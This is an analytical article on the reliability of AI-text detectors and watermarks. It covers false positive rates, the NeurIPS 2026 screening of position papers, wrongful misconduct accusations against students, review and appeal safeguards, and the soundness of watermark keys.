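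A detector with a low false positive rate can still have little power to catch AI-written text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite abstracts, and sent Pangram 400 rewrites from each. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. Two authors who break the same rule can therefore face very different risks of being caught, depending on which model they use.

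Their own trained detectors, each calibrated to flag 1% of human abstracts, behaved similarly. Detectors trained on a company's earlier models usually caught more than 85% of rewrites by its next model, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'.

An institution might respond by running a separate detector for every model and flagging a text if any of them fires. With 23 detectors, each calibrated to flag 1% of human text, this flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the figure would have been 20.6%. When Nakajima and Mizuno calibrated the 23 detectors together as a single test, false flags fell to about 1%, and the test still caught 99.3% of rewrites from the median version. The operator therefore has to calibrate the complete rule that decides who is flagged,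 not just each detector's threshold.

### How NeurIPS screened its position papers

NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. In 2026, its rules required humans to substantially write each paper and allowed AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to declare how they had used AI. The track's chairs then ran Pangram 3.3.2 on all 969 submissions and described what followed in NeurIPS (2026).

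Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window when that probability is above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if a person wrote some of it, as long as every window looks at least partly AI-written.

The chairs found that 273 submissions, or 28.2%, scored 100%. This surprised them, because audits had put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, and an earlier check of papers accepted at ICLR 2026 had found that only 1% were AI-generated. In the previous year's position paper track, 8.2% of submissions had scored 100%.

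The control for Pangram was 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble many position papers. These papers predate ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or higher, whereas 70.5% of the 2026 submissions did.

A few AI-written sentences can cause a 300-word window to be flagged, so the chairs also tried smaller windows. They had ChatGPT write ten position papers and scored them at each size. All ten scored 100% with the default windows. With windows of about 100 words, they averaged 91%, and seven scored at least 90%. With 50-word windows, the average fell to 62%. The chairs chose 100 words, which reduced the share of submissions scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%.

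They then applied the following rules.

| Pangram score | Additional condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another paper rejected | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The author declared no AI use, or declared nothing | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

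The chairs rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, with no appeal under ordinary circumstances. For the other 123, authors had until 15 June to show that they had followed the policy. They had to provide a version history with one checkpoint from before they used AI and another from just after its largest edits. They also had to provide an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance and that humans had checked its changes. The chairs also allowed for "well-motivated equivalents".

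### What 159 unflagged papers can certify

If Pangram's true false positive rate on such papers is p, the chance that it flags none of 159 is (1 − p)¹⁵⁹, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.9%. The control therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 1.9%. At that rate, Pangram would have falsely flagged about 18 of the 969 submissions if humans had written them all. A rate of 0.1% would have produced about one false flag, but to show with the same confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.1%, the chairs would have needed 2,995 human papers with no flags.

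The paper-level rate is probably much lower than 1.9%, because a paper's score depends on many windows. Suppose a paper has 20 windows and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag. The chance that at least half are flagged is then about two in a million billion. Real windows are not independent because the same person wrote them all, so an author whose style resembles AI prose could have many flagged at once. Even so, a few stray errors could not give a human paper a high score.

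More importantly, the control tested a different rule from the one the chairs applied. They scored the 2022 papers with the default windows but switched to 100-word windows for their decisions, and they reported no result for the 159 papers at that size. The change could raise or lower the share of human papers flagged. Janga and Zhan showed that if human texts have the same average score at every length, a threshold that flags 1% of them at one length will flag about 9% at a third of that length, because scores vary more on shorter texts. In their tests, a Binoculars threshold set to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens flagged 19% at 100 tokens. For two other detectors, which give human texts lower scores when they are shorter, the rate dropped to about 3%.

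Pangram is a different kind of detector. Smaller windows lowered the scores of both the ChatGPT papers and the submissions, and they probably lowered those of human papers too. But the chairs could have checked this directly by running the 2022 papers again.

They did test 100-word passages from ten of those papers after GPT-5.5 had altered them in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages that the AI had edited in permitted ways, and none in which it had written 20% or less of the text. The 2022 papers could not show how Pangram treats permitted AI editing, because nobody had polished them with ChatGPT, as authors in 2026 were allowed to do. However, zero flags in ten passages is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 26%.

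### The chairs' reasons and the objections

The chairs argued that a paper written by AI shifts work from its authors to its reviewers. The text is often slick but may not express what the authors meant, and a reviewer can't tell whether anyone has checked it. The chairs accepted that some authors use AI heavily but responsibly. Since these authors often can't be distinguished from careless ones, the chairs thought it wrong to make the research community do the work of telling them apart, and placed the burden of proof on the authors.

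Their conclusion about the track as a whole is secure, because false positives cannot explain why 70.5% of submissions scored at least 50% when none of the 2022 papers did. Even if the final rule had a false positive rate of 1.9%, it would have wrongly flagged about 18 of the 301 papers that the chairs acted on, or 6%. At the audited rate of 0.1%, it would have wrongly flagged at most one.

For its 2026 conference, ICLR instead used detectors only to pick out papers for closer checking. Because of possible false positives, the organisers would act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or references that do not exist. This was easier for ICLR than for NeurIPS because ICLR allowed AI writing if authors disclosed it and took responsibility for the content. NeurIPS had banned the writing itself, and a well-written AI paper may contain no error for a reviewer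 to find.

The treatment of declarations is harder to defend. If an author declared no AI use, as someone who used none truthfully would, the chairs rejected the paper at a score of 50%. If an author admitted to some AI use and no other condition counted against them, the chairs did not reject the paper below 80%. The rule makes sense as a way to catch people who lied, but it applied the lowest threshold to the authors whom a false positive would harm most.

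The second row of the table has a similar flaw. One rejection lowered the threshold for an author's other papers, so a false flag on one paper made a false flag on another more likely. If Pangram tends to misclassify a particular author's writing, both papers would score high for the same reason, and the second score would add little independent evidence.

A larger calibration set could show how often the complete rule, with its windows, thresholds and extra conditions, flags human authors. But the calculation would have to be repeated for each new detector. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, less than four months after the deadline for the authors' evidence.

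## The case against accusing anyone on a score alone

Even with better calibration, the NeurIPS chairs could not tell from a score alone whether a particular flagged author had broken the policy. Many universities and some adjudicators therefore oppose punishing an author without evidence beyond the score.

Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, arguing that universities should stop using AI detectors altogether, mainly because nobody can check a result. A plagiarism checker shows the source that a student's text matches, so both sides can compare the two, whereas an AI score comes with no source to compare. Developers measure error rates on texts whose origin they know, but in a misconduct case the origin is in dispute.

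A score alone gives the accused little to answer. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a paramedic student at Australian Catholic University whose essay a detector had marked as 84% AI-written. When the student asked for further evidence, the university sent a copy of the same essay without the highlighting.

### An average rate and one student

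Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags one human essay in 10,000, the rate Pangram gives for its own product. Suppose also that all the false flags fall on one student in a thousand, whose natural style resembles machine prose and who has a 10% chance of a false flag on every essay. A teacher who knows nothing else about a flagged student can use the average false-flag rate. At that rate, the detector is 9,000 times as likely to flag a machine-written essay as a human one, so if machines wrote 2% of essays, a flag has a 99.5% chance of being right.

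Now the teacher learns that the detector flagged this student once before, and that an inquiry found that the student had written the earlier essay. In this example, only the susceptible students receive false flags, so this student must be one of them. For such a student, the detector is only nine times as likely to flag a machine-written essay as an honest one. If the student was no more likely than others to use AI, the probability that the second flag is right is about 16%, even though the score and the advertised error rate have not changed.

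The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles complaints from students in England and Wales, describes a similar real case in *AI and academic misconduct*. An autistic student received a mark of zero for an essay. The student told the university that its software had flagged an earlier essay too, and that staff had then accepted that no AI was involved. The university rejected the appeal. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, partly because the panel had not properly considered the student's notes and planning. The university then reconsidered the case and decided that there had been no misconduct.

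### Accusations that did not stand

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York trial judge annulled a finding against Orion Newby, a first-year student. His professor had given his essay a zero after Turnitin's AI detector returned a score of 100%. Newby said he had written the essay himself, and his parents ran it through two other detectors, which both put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. The university's academic integrity officer upheld the accusation without considering those results, then handled the appeal as well.

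Marber found the decision "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. She did not rule on who wrote the essay, and the two scores of 0% do not settle that either, since detectors also miss machine-written text. She objected that the university had ignored evidence in Newby's favour, denied him an adviser and offered an appeal to the person who had already decided against him. The professor had also weakened his own accusation by encouraging Newby to contest it.

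Internal documents from Australian Catholic University (ACU), seen by the Australian broadcaster ABC, recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called the figures "substantially overstated" but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. It also said it immediately dismissed any case that relied only on Turnitin's detector, but the documents indicated that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025.

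One nursing student waited six months for ACU to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" during that time, and she believes this was partly why she didn't get a graduate position. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, October 2026) reports on a University of Houston-Downtown student who received an F for alleged AI use and won an appeal.

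Authors seldom have anywhere to appeal. In the October 2026 NPR report, Johnston describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client told McGraw that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw believes the result lost her the job of writing the full book proposal, but the client told NPR that she had chosen another writer for experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to make her prose look more human.

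A clearer error occurred in late 2022, when the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her own 2019 book and one detector classified a passage as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. A published book may be unusually predictable to language models because they trained on it, which misleads detectors that measure predictability.

### Institutions that gave up detector scores

Several universities have stopped using detector scores. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites cost, bias and unreliability. In the university's own tests, the tool labelled human writing as 100% AI-generated more than once. Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) announced that the university would disable the feature on all campuses from January 2026 to foster trust and clarity. Cape Times (2025) reported that the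 University of Cape Town had also dropped the scores.

Other universities never adopted AI detectors. James Cook University's *Researchers warn AI detection tools unfit for student assessment* quotes the university's deputy vice-chancellor for education as saying that detectors are unreliable and cannot keep up with new AI models. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) states that the university's staff have never had access to detectors and that neither a score nor an academic's instinct is credible evidence of misconduct.

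Universities sometimes ban scores for reasons other than accuracy. The University of New England (UNE) in Australia switched off Turnitin's AI indicator in February 2026 because it had redesigned its assessment. Students may use AI freely in learning tasks, and they complete the tasks that certify what they know under controlled conditions. Australia's regulator, TEQSA, has encouraged this kind of redesign in its guide *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*. According to Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia*, the guide describes detecting AI use with certainty as "all but impossible".

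The OIA takes a milder view in its *Casework note*, which allows universities to use detector reports if they share them with the student, understand the software's limits and weigh the result against other evidence. The burden of proving misconduct is on the university. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* similarly favours responsible use and training over outright bans, but warns that detectors may give conflicting results for the same essay.

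### How certain an accuser should be

The strength of evidence that an accusation needs depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let a missed case cost 1 and a false accusation cost c, and let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the author is guilty. Accusing the author has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, and dropping the matter has an expected cost of p. Accusing is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)c is less than p, which rearranges to

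p > c/(1 + c).

If wrongly punishing a student is 100 times as bad as missing a cheat (c = 100), the accuser needs a probability of guilt above 100/101, or about 99%. Many universities convict when guilt is more likely than not, the standard lawyers call the balance of probabilities. That is the rule for c = 1, which treats the two errors as equally bad.

The rule is easier to apply to a flag when written in terms of odds, as p/(1 − p) > c. A flag multiplies the odds of guilt by the ratio of the detector's power to its false positive rate. The table shows how common AI text must be before a flag alone satisfies the rule, for two detectors with 90% power.

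| Cost of a false accusation, c | Probability of guilt required | AI share required if α = 1% | AI share required if α = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 10% | 0.11% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 53% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 92% | 10% |

Bassett and colleagues argue that a score can never meet the balance of probabilities, because nobody knows what share of the essays machines wrote. The table doesn't support a claim that strong. At c = 1, even with the weaker detector, a university only needs to know that the share is above 1.1%. Their argument is much stronger at c = 100, where the same detector would justify an accusation only if machines wrote more than half of the essays.

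They also argue, correctly, that no detector can prove a text is AI-generated, because a human could have written any given text. But a pattern that a human would be very unlikely to produce by chance can still be strong evidence of AI authorship, as with the 36-token watermarked passage.

A flag from the better detector would satisfy the rule at c = 100 in any class where more than 1.1% of essays are machine-written, so even someone who cares a great deal about false accusations could accept such a score in principle. The disagreement is then about whether the detector's average error rate applies to the student in question, and the earlier example shows that it can be far off.

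There is no formula for c. A false accusation can make one person lose a degree or a career, while the harm from a missed case is usually spread over many people. But that harm is real. In a study by Scarfe and colleagues that the University of Sydney cites, researchers secretly submitted AI-written answers to five undergraduate take-home exams. Markers missed 94% of the AI-written answers. On average, these answers scored half a grade boundary above the work of real students, who were competing for the same marks.

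### When a second review helps

Defenders of detectors usually reply that a flag only opens an inquiry, and that human reviewers will clear the innocent. Turnitin itself warns that its report should not be the sole basis for action against a student. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts and a reviewer wrongly condemns 5% of human texts. If their errors are independent, only 0.05% of human authors, or one in 2,000, fail both stages. In general, the share who fail both is

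α × the probability that the reviewer confirms the flag, given that a human wrote the flagged text.

Rerunning the same detector on the same text gives the same result, so the error rate stays at 1%. A different detector helps only to the extent that it makes mistakes on different texts, and several detectors flagged McGraw's sample at once. Bassett and colleagues compare agreement among detectors to agreement among phrenologists, which overstates the case because detectors do sometimes disagree.

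A reviewer who has seen the score can't give an independent judgment, because people tend to trust automated results too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Bassett and colleagues describe staff who respond to a flag by searching the essay for supposed signs of AI, such as neat punctuation or the word "delve". The staff find these signs because they are common in human writing. If a reviewer influenced in this way confirms 80% of false flags, the share of human authors wrongly accused falls only from 1% to 0.8%.

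Experiments show that beliefs about authorship change how people judge a text. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites work by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred identical academic texts when the label gave a human author, even when the label was wrong. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) found a bias of 13.7 percentage points towards literary texts labelled as human. Readers even praised or criticised the same feature depending on the label. AI judges had a bias of 34.3 points, so an AI reviewer should not see the label either. These experiments measured opinions of quality, not verdicts on misconduct, but knowing the score could sway a reviewer in the same way. Universities could avoid this by mixing flagged essays with unflagged ones and withholding the scores.

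### How well people recognise AI text

Even a blind review depends on how well the reader can recognise AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged short self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy, about chance. Teachers do little better. In an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke, covered in the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and misjudged 36% of human ones.

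People who often write with AI can do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid readers to judge batches of 60 non-fiction articles. Half of each batch came from American publications, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles. The readers did not see detector scores and had to explain every decision.

The last column of the table shows what a detector's 1% false positive rate would fall to after review by each group, if the reviewers' errors were independent of the detector's.

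| Readers | AI texts they called AI | Human texts they called AI | Human authors who fail both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four readers who did not use AI for writing | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.52% |
| 63 lecturers | 57% | 36% | 0.36% |
| Five frequent users, average on the first batch | 92.7% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| Majority vote of the five, all batches | 99.3% | 0 of 150 | at most 0.02% |

The "at most" allows for the small sample, since finding no errors on 150 human articles is compatible with an error rate of up to 2%. An ordinary lecturer reviewing the flagged texts would cut the false accusations to about a third, but would also clear 43% of the AI texts the detector caught. The readers who did not use AI performed close to chance, yet rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5.

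A panel of five experienced readers would be a good safeguard, and would cost $10 per essay at the $2 per text that each reader was paid. A single expert is less dependable. In the batch that included articles by the model Claude, one of the five called 30% of the human articles AI-written. The experts also relied mostly on overused words and formulaic structure, and a trained detector may be sensitive to the same features. A person who writes that way could be wrongly flagged at both stages, so the true error rate is probably higher than the rate in the last column.

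It is unclear how much training could improve ordinary reviewers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* mentions training that raised accuracy to only about 55%, but *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that Czech speakers improved significantly when they were told after each answer whether they were right. They also became better at recognizing when they were unsure, which may matter as much on a disciplinary panel.

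AI models could also act as reviewers. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that the leading closed models now match trained detectors, with false positive rates near zero on 9,687 English documents by human authors. This contradicts the earlier claim by Bassett and colleagues, who reject AI reviewers because they say language models cannot recognise AI writing. Such a model could give a useful second opinion if its rare errors fall on different authors from the detector's.

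### Drafts, interviews and appeals

Notes, drafts and version histories add a different kind of evidence because they record how someone produced the text. An unusual style can mislead a detector or a reader, but it doesn't affect whether a student has a half-finished draft from two weeks before the deadline.

Suppose that, when nobody has told students to keep a draft history, 30% of honest students can show a convincing one, compared with 5% of those who used AI. A convincing history then divides the odds of guilt by six. If the odds after a flag were ten to one, the probability of guilt would fall from 91% to 63%. A missing history would raise it only from 91% to 93%, because most honest students don't have one either. This supports Bassett and colleagues' view that universities should not treat missing drafts as proof of guilt, and should announce in advance if they want students to keep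 them.

A version history can also be faked. Bassett and colleagues warn, as does the University of Sydney, that AI tools can generate drafts and revise a document over time, much as a person would. As more students use such tools, a version history will become weaker evidence of authorship. Curtin recommends that its students use Grammarly's Authorship function, but Bassett and colleagues object that recording every keystroke makes students write defensively.

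Universities can also question students about their work in an oral examination, or viva. In one OIA case, a student told the examiners that AI had helped to write a dissertation, which the student had not declared on the submission form. The OIA found the complaint against the university not justified. Bassett and colleagues dismiss confessions made after a flag as no better than horoscopes. That is a fair warning about admissions made under pressure, but it is hard to accept when a student freely describes undeclared AI use.

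An interview helps only if the panel handles it fairly. In another OIA case, the university said that a student had admitted to using AI for translation and paraphrasing, but the transcript showed that the student had mentioned only looking up synonyms on Google. The university had also not considered notes and drafts, although its own procedures required it to. In a third case, a university questioned a student long after the submission without sharing its evidence first, then took gaps in the student's knowledge as proof.

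Appeals correct only the errors that people appeal against. If half of the wrongly punished students appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, 60% of the wrongly punished students will still be punished. All three students whose complaints the OIA upheld in whole or in part had already lost an appeal at their own university, as had Newby. These cases cannot show how often appeals fail, because students who win at their university have no reason to take their case further.

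### Measuring the share of AI text without accusing anyone

Some uses of detectors do not require a verdict on any author. A university deciding whether to replace take-home essays needs to know how common AI writing is, which it can estimate from the share of essays the detector flags.

Let f be the flagged share and s the true share of machine-written documents. The flags consist of the machine-written documents that the detector catches and the human ones that it flags by mistake, so f = power × s + α(1 − s). Solving for s gives

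s = (f − α) / (power − α).

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, estimates the share of AI-written documents in a collection from the share a detector flags. If a detector with 80% power and a false positive rate (α) of 1% flags 3% of a collection, the estimated share is 0.02/0.79, or about 2.5%. In a collection of 10,000 documents, humans wrote about 97 of the 300 flagged ones. Accusing all 300 authors would be wrong, but the false positives do not distort the estimate, because the formula subtracts them.

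The estimate still depends on knowing α. If the true false positive rate were 2%, the estimated share would be only 1.3%, and at 3% there would be no evidence of any AI text. An error in α matters much less when AI text is common. If the detector flagged half of the collection, changing α from 1% to 2% would lower the estimate only from 62.0% to 61.5%.

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applied this correction to papers on the research archive arXiv, taking the false positive rate from papers published between 2020 and 2022. It assumed that the detectors missed no machine-written papers, which is cautious because it lowers the estimate. In the example above, the same assumption would reduce the answer from 2.5% to 2.0%.

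Estimates for the web are far higher. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) cites Graphite's finding that nearly half the English pages in a random sample from Common Crawl, a public web archive, were primarily AI-generated. A false positive rate of one or two per cent could not explain a figure that large, but a detector's error rate may vary across web pages, which differ greatly in length and language.

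*The uneven rise* measures six detectors on four benchmark collections and on 30 web crawls from before capable language models existed. It estimates their error rates separately for different text lengths and for English and other languages. A statistical model then estimates those rates together with the share of AI text, so the margin of error includes uncertainty about the detectors as well as the sample.

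These methods provide no way to enforce a rule against an individual. A university that estimates 2.5% of essays broke its ban still has no grounds to act against any particular student, and students who follow the ban have no protection against those who ignore it. Sydney and UNE can accept this because they check what students know in supervised assessments and allow AI elsewhere. Editors and conference organisers cannot supervise authors in that way.

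Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation". He does not screen manuscripts with detectors, but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. A quiet rejection spares the author's reputation, but an author rejected because of a false flag still loses the sale and may never learn why.

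## Does a watermark's error rate hold for the one key in use?

An author cannot influence how a watermark key assigns its random numbers, which partly answers the case against scores. But this argument establishes only the average false positive rate over all the keys a designer might draw. A platform may use a single key for millions of texts, and that key's rate may differ from the average.

Early watermarking papers hardly tested the reasoning on human writing. They checked false positive rates on about 500 texts, and even zero false positives in 500 texts cannot rule out a rate of 0.6%. Fernandez and colleagues (2023) scored 100,000 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia, in several languages, under ten keys each. That gave a million results for each version of the green-list and Gumbel-max schemes, all on text with no watermark. When they calculated p-values from the z-score, far more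 passages passed the threshold than the theory predicted. Exact p-value formulas removed part of the excess, and repeated phrases explained most of the rest.

### How repeated phrases produce false flags

One of the passages was an entry on a genus of thrips, which are small insects, followed by a long run of repeated tokens. The passage had no watermark, but its p-value in the green-list test was about 10⁻²¹. A quarter of the vocabulary was green, so a passage of 256 tokens should contain about 64 green tokens by chance. To get a p-value of 10⁻²¹, it would need about 136 green tokens.

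In this test, the green list at each position depended on the two preceding tokens. Whenever the same three tokens recur, the detector rebuilds the same list and gets the same result for the third token. If a line break is green after two line breaks, every further line break in a run adds to the green count. The formula treats these results as independent coin tosses, even though the first determines all the rest.

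If a single combination of three tokens fills half of a 256-token passage, a quarter of all keys will make that combination green. The passage will then have about 160 green tokens and a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶. Repetition therefore breaks the guarantee even as an average over keys. Even mild repetition raises the false positive rate. If every combination in a text occurs exactly twice, the standard deviation of the green count is √2 times what the formula assumes, and a threshold of z > 4 has a false positive rate of 0.23% instead of 0.003%.

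The remedy is to count each combination of context and token only once per text. Fernandez and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that counts only one token after each context, but it discards more text and so detects less of the watermarked material. With the first rule, the measured false positive rates matched the theory, except for a slight excess when the random numbers didn't depend on any preceding token.

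They also found that longer contexts brought the z-score's error rates closer to the theoretical rates, because long phrases rarely recur. But the context would have to be much longer than eight tokens, and a watermark with a context that long survives little editing.

Repetition causes more trouble in some languages than in others. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) describes a watermark that works on bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so that models with different vocabularies can share one key and detector. Each byte gets a random number between 0 and 1 that depends on the key and the preceding bytes, and the detector tests whether the average is unusually high. Wang and Li scored human texts of up to 400 characters under five keys, using 1,000 texts from each English collection, 1,500 in Chinese and 1,500 in German.

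The table shows the share of results on human-written text above two thresholds. In theory, 2.28% should exceed z = 2 and 0.135% should exceed z = 3.

| Human text | Above 2, all repeats counted | Above 2, repeats counted once | Above 3, all repeats counted | Above 3, repeats counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 2.7% | 2.0% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| English Wikipedia | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
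| English answers to questions | 3.0% | 2.4% | 0.24% | 0.20% |
| Chinese web pages | 5.1% | 1.9% | 1.31% | 0.08% |
| German web pages | 4.0% | 2.1% | 0.63% | 0.08% |

The excess grows at stricter thresholds. At z > 4, the theoretical rate is 0.003%, but 0.48% of the Chinese results exceeded the threshold when every repeat was counted, about 150 times the theoretical rate. Counting repeats once reduced this to zero, though 7,500 results are too few to rule out a rate of 0.04%. An operator who tested only English text would have missed most of the problem.

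These measurements pool results from five keys, as the 2023 experiment did with ten. They support the average error rate but do not show how much the rate varies from key to key.

### Two promises about error rates

Gloaguen and colleagues distinguish two promises that a watermark test can make. The weaker one is soundness over the key. It holds if, for every text x and every α,

Pr over keys [p-value of x ≤ α] ≤ α.

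This condition treats the text as fixed and the key as random. Most published watermarks satisfy it, but it allows some keys to have very high error rates.

Gloaguen and colleagues describe a deliberately naive scheme in which the key randomly sorts the vocabulary into 100 classes, and the detector flags a text if its last token belongs to the first class. For any given text, the chance of being flagged over random keys is 1%. But if 90% of human texts end with a full stop, the one key in a hundred that puts the full stop in the first class flags more than 90% of human texts, while the remaining keys flag about 0.1% on average. The average over all keys is exactly 1%, but a platform that uses a single key can have a much higher or lower error rate.

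The stronger promise is soundness given a key. For a population of human texts, let F be the share that the detector flags under a particular key. The condition is that, for every population and every α,

Pr over keys [F > α] ≤ β.

If β is 5%, an operator who draws a key at random has at most a 5% chance of getting one whose false positive rate on that population is above α.

The definition fixes the population before the key is drawn, so a key that works for English may not work for Finnish. With 20 languages and β at 5%, the definition allows a key's error rate to exceed α in one language on average. A population can also be a single author's work, so at the same β, up to 50,000 of a million authors could on average face a personal error rate above α under the platform's key. The definition limits how many keys exceed α, but not by how much they exceed it.

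A test can pass a check on one collection of human texts and still fail the weaker promise. An early design by Gloaguen and colleagues' AI agents combined a watermark test with a classifier for machine prose. It passed a check on 5,000 English human texts under a single key, but at a nominal false positive rate of 1%, it flagged 31% of chatbot replies that had no watermark. The classifier ignored the key, so it flagged the same texts under every key.

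### Repairing the guarantee with Markov's inequality

The operator can turn the weaker guarantee into the stronger one by multiplying every p-value by 1/β (20 if β is 5%) before comparing it with α.

After the correction, the detector flags a text only if its original p-value was at most αβ. Soundness over the key limits the chance of this to αβ for any one human text and a random key. People write without knowing the key, so the same limit applies to a whole population, and the average of F over keys is at most αβ. By Markov's inequality, F can then exceed α for at most a share β of keys, because a larger share would by itself bring the average above αβ.

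The correction is practical for unedited text. When 65% of the tokens are green, an operator needs roughly 90 more tokens to keep the same power, whether α is 1% or one in 100,000.

Markov's inequality also limits the risk of an unlucky key for a platform that makes no correction. If a test is sound over the key, at most one key in ten has a false positive rate above 10α, and at most one in a thousand above 1,000α. A platform that sets α at one in a billion therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of drawing a key whose real rate is above one in a million. This is a good argument for very strict thresholds, because the margin that protects against large batches also protects against unlucky keys, and an operator who sets α at 1% doesn't have that margin.

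### Established watermarks that failed the check

Gloaguen and colleagues tested three established schemes for soundness given a key. They drew 1,000 keys and scored 20,000 texts of 512 tokens under each. Half of the texts were chatbot replies without a watermark, and the rest were Wikipedia articles in ten languages. For α of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, they counted the keys that flagged significantly more than a share α of the texts. With β = 5%, they rejected a scheme if roughly 90 or more of the 1,000 keys did so.

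Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text both failed in the configurations tested, while TextSeal passed. Of the 52 schemes the AI agents submitted, 23 would have failed without a correction to their p-values. These results do not show that Google's or Anthropic's deployed detectors fail, since a company may use another configuration and may have checked its key.

A scheme can also fail this test when some keys exceed α only slightly. If a detector's average false positive rate is exactly α, any variation between keys puts some of them above α, and 20,000 texts are enough to reveal small differences. At α = 5%, a key counts as suspicious once it flags about 5.4% of the texts. Multiplying the p-values by 1.08 or less was enough for all but one of the agents' schemes to pass.

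The full correction by a factor of 20 is therefore much stricter than most of these schemes need. Compared with the smallest factor that passed the check, it lowered the share of paraphrased replies caught at α = 1% by 16.3 percentage points on average, because paraphrasing leaves little of the watermark. For the best scheme from one agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the share fell from 83% to 70%. The smaller factors reduced the share by at most 2.5 points compared with no correction.

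An operator who chooses the smaller factor relies on a measurement instead of a proof. The measurement covers error rates down to 0.1% on texts of 512 tokens, and it provides little evidence about error rates of one in a million or about whole books.

### Why long documents are the most exposed

Fernandez and colleagues (2025) explain how a key's error rate can be off even when the detector counts repeated text only once. Some phrases are much more common than others in any language. A key may happen to mark slightly more than half of the common ones as green, so human writers use 50.5% green tokens instead of 50%.

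Such a small difference is harmless in a short text. With half the vocabulary green, a text of T scored tokens has a standard deviation of √T/2 green tokens. A green share of 0.505 adds 0.005T tokens on average, which raises the z-score by

0.005T / (√T/2) = 0.01√T.

The shift grows with the length of the text, but the threshold is fixed. The table gives the resulting false positive rates. The last column uses Markov's inequality to give the largest share of keys that could have a rate at least as high as the one in the third column, if the test's false positive rate averaged over keys is no higher than claimed.

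| Tokens scored | Shift in z | Real rate if α = 0.1% | Real rate if α = 1 in a million | Largest share of keys this bad at α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.16% | 2 in a million | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.28% | 5 in a million | 36% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.8% | 87 in a million | 5% |
| 100,000 | 3.16 | 53% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

The drift nearly triples a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1% for an essay of 1,000 tokens and raises it to about 2% for a thesis chapter of 10,000 tokens. A book of 100,000 tokens would more likely than not be falsely flagged.

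The last column shows that at most one key in 500 can flag half or more of all human-written books at a nominal error rate of 0.1%. Counting repeats once keeps such keys rare, because a common phrase then adds only one token to the count however often a book uses it. This limit does not apply to detectors that count every repeat.

The drift is also a reason to be cautious about pooling texts from one account. Its effect is small for twenty short posts, but several years of posts could easily reach 100,000 tokens.

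For long documents, an operator could require a larger surplus of green tokens, for example by testing whether the green share is above 51% instead of 50%. For 10,000 tokens at α = 0.1%, this raises the required share from about 51.5% to 52.5%. Human writing that averages 50.5% green tokens would then exceed the threshold in about 2 of every 100,000 texts, and a text with 65% green tokens would still exceed it easily.

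### Choosing a key before using it

A platform can also check its key before it watermarks anything. Fernandez and colleagues tested 50 candidate keys for each combination of vocabulary and watermark. They scored 100 texts of 800 characters with every key and kept the key whose p-values were spread most evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be when there is no watermark. They then ran the chosen keys on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents to verify that the measured false positive rates matched the theory. The documents averaged 715 tokens and ran up to 100,000.

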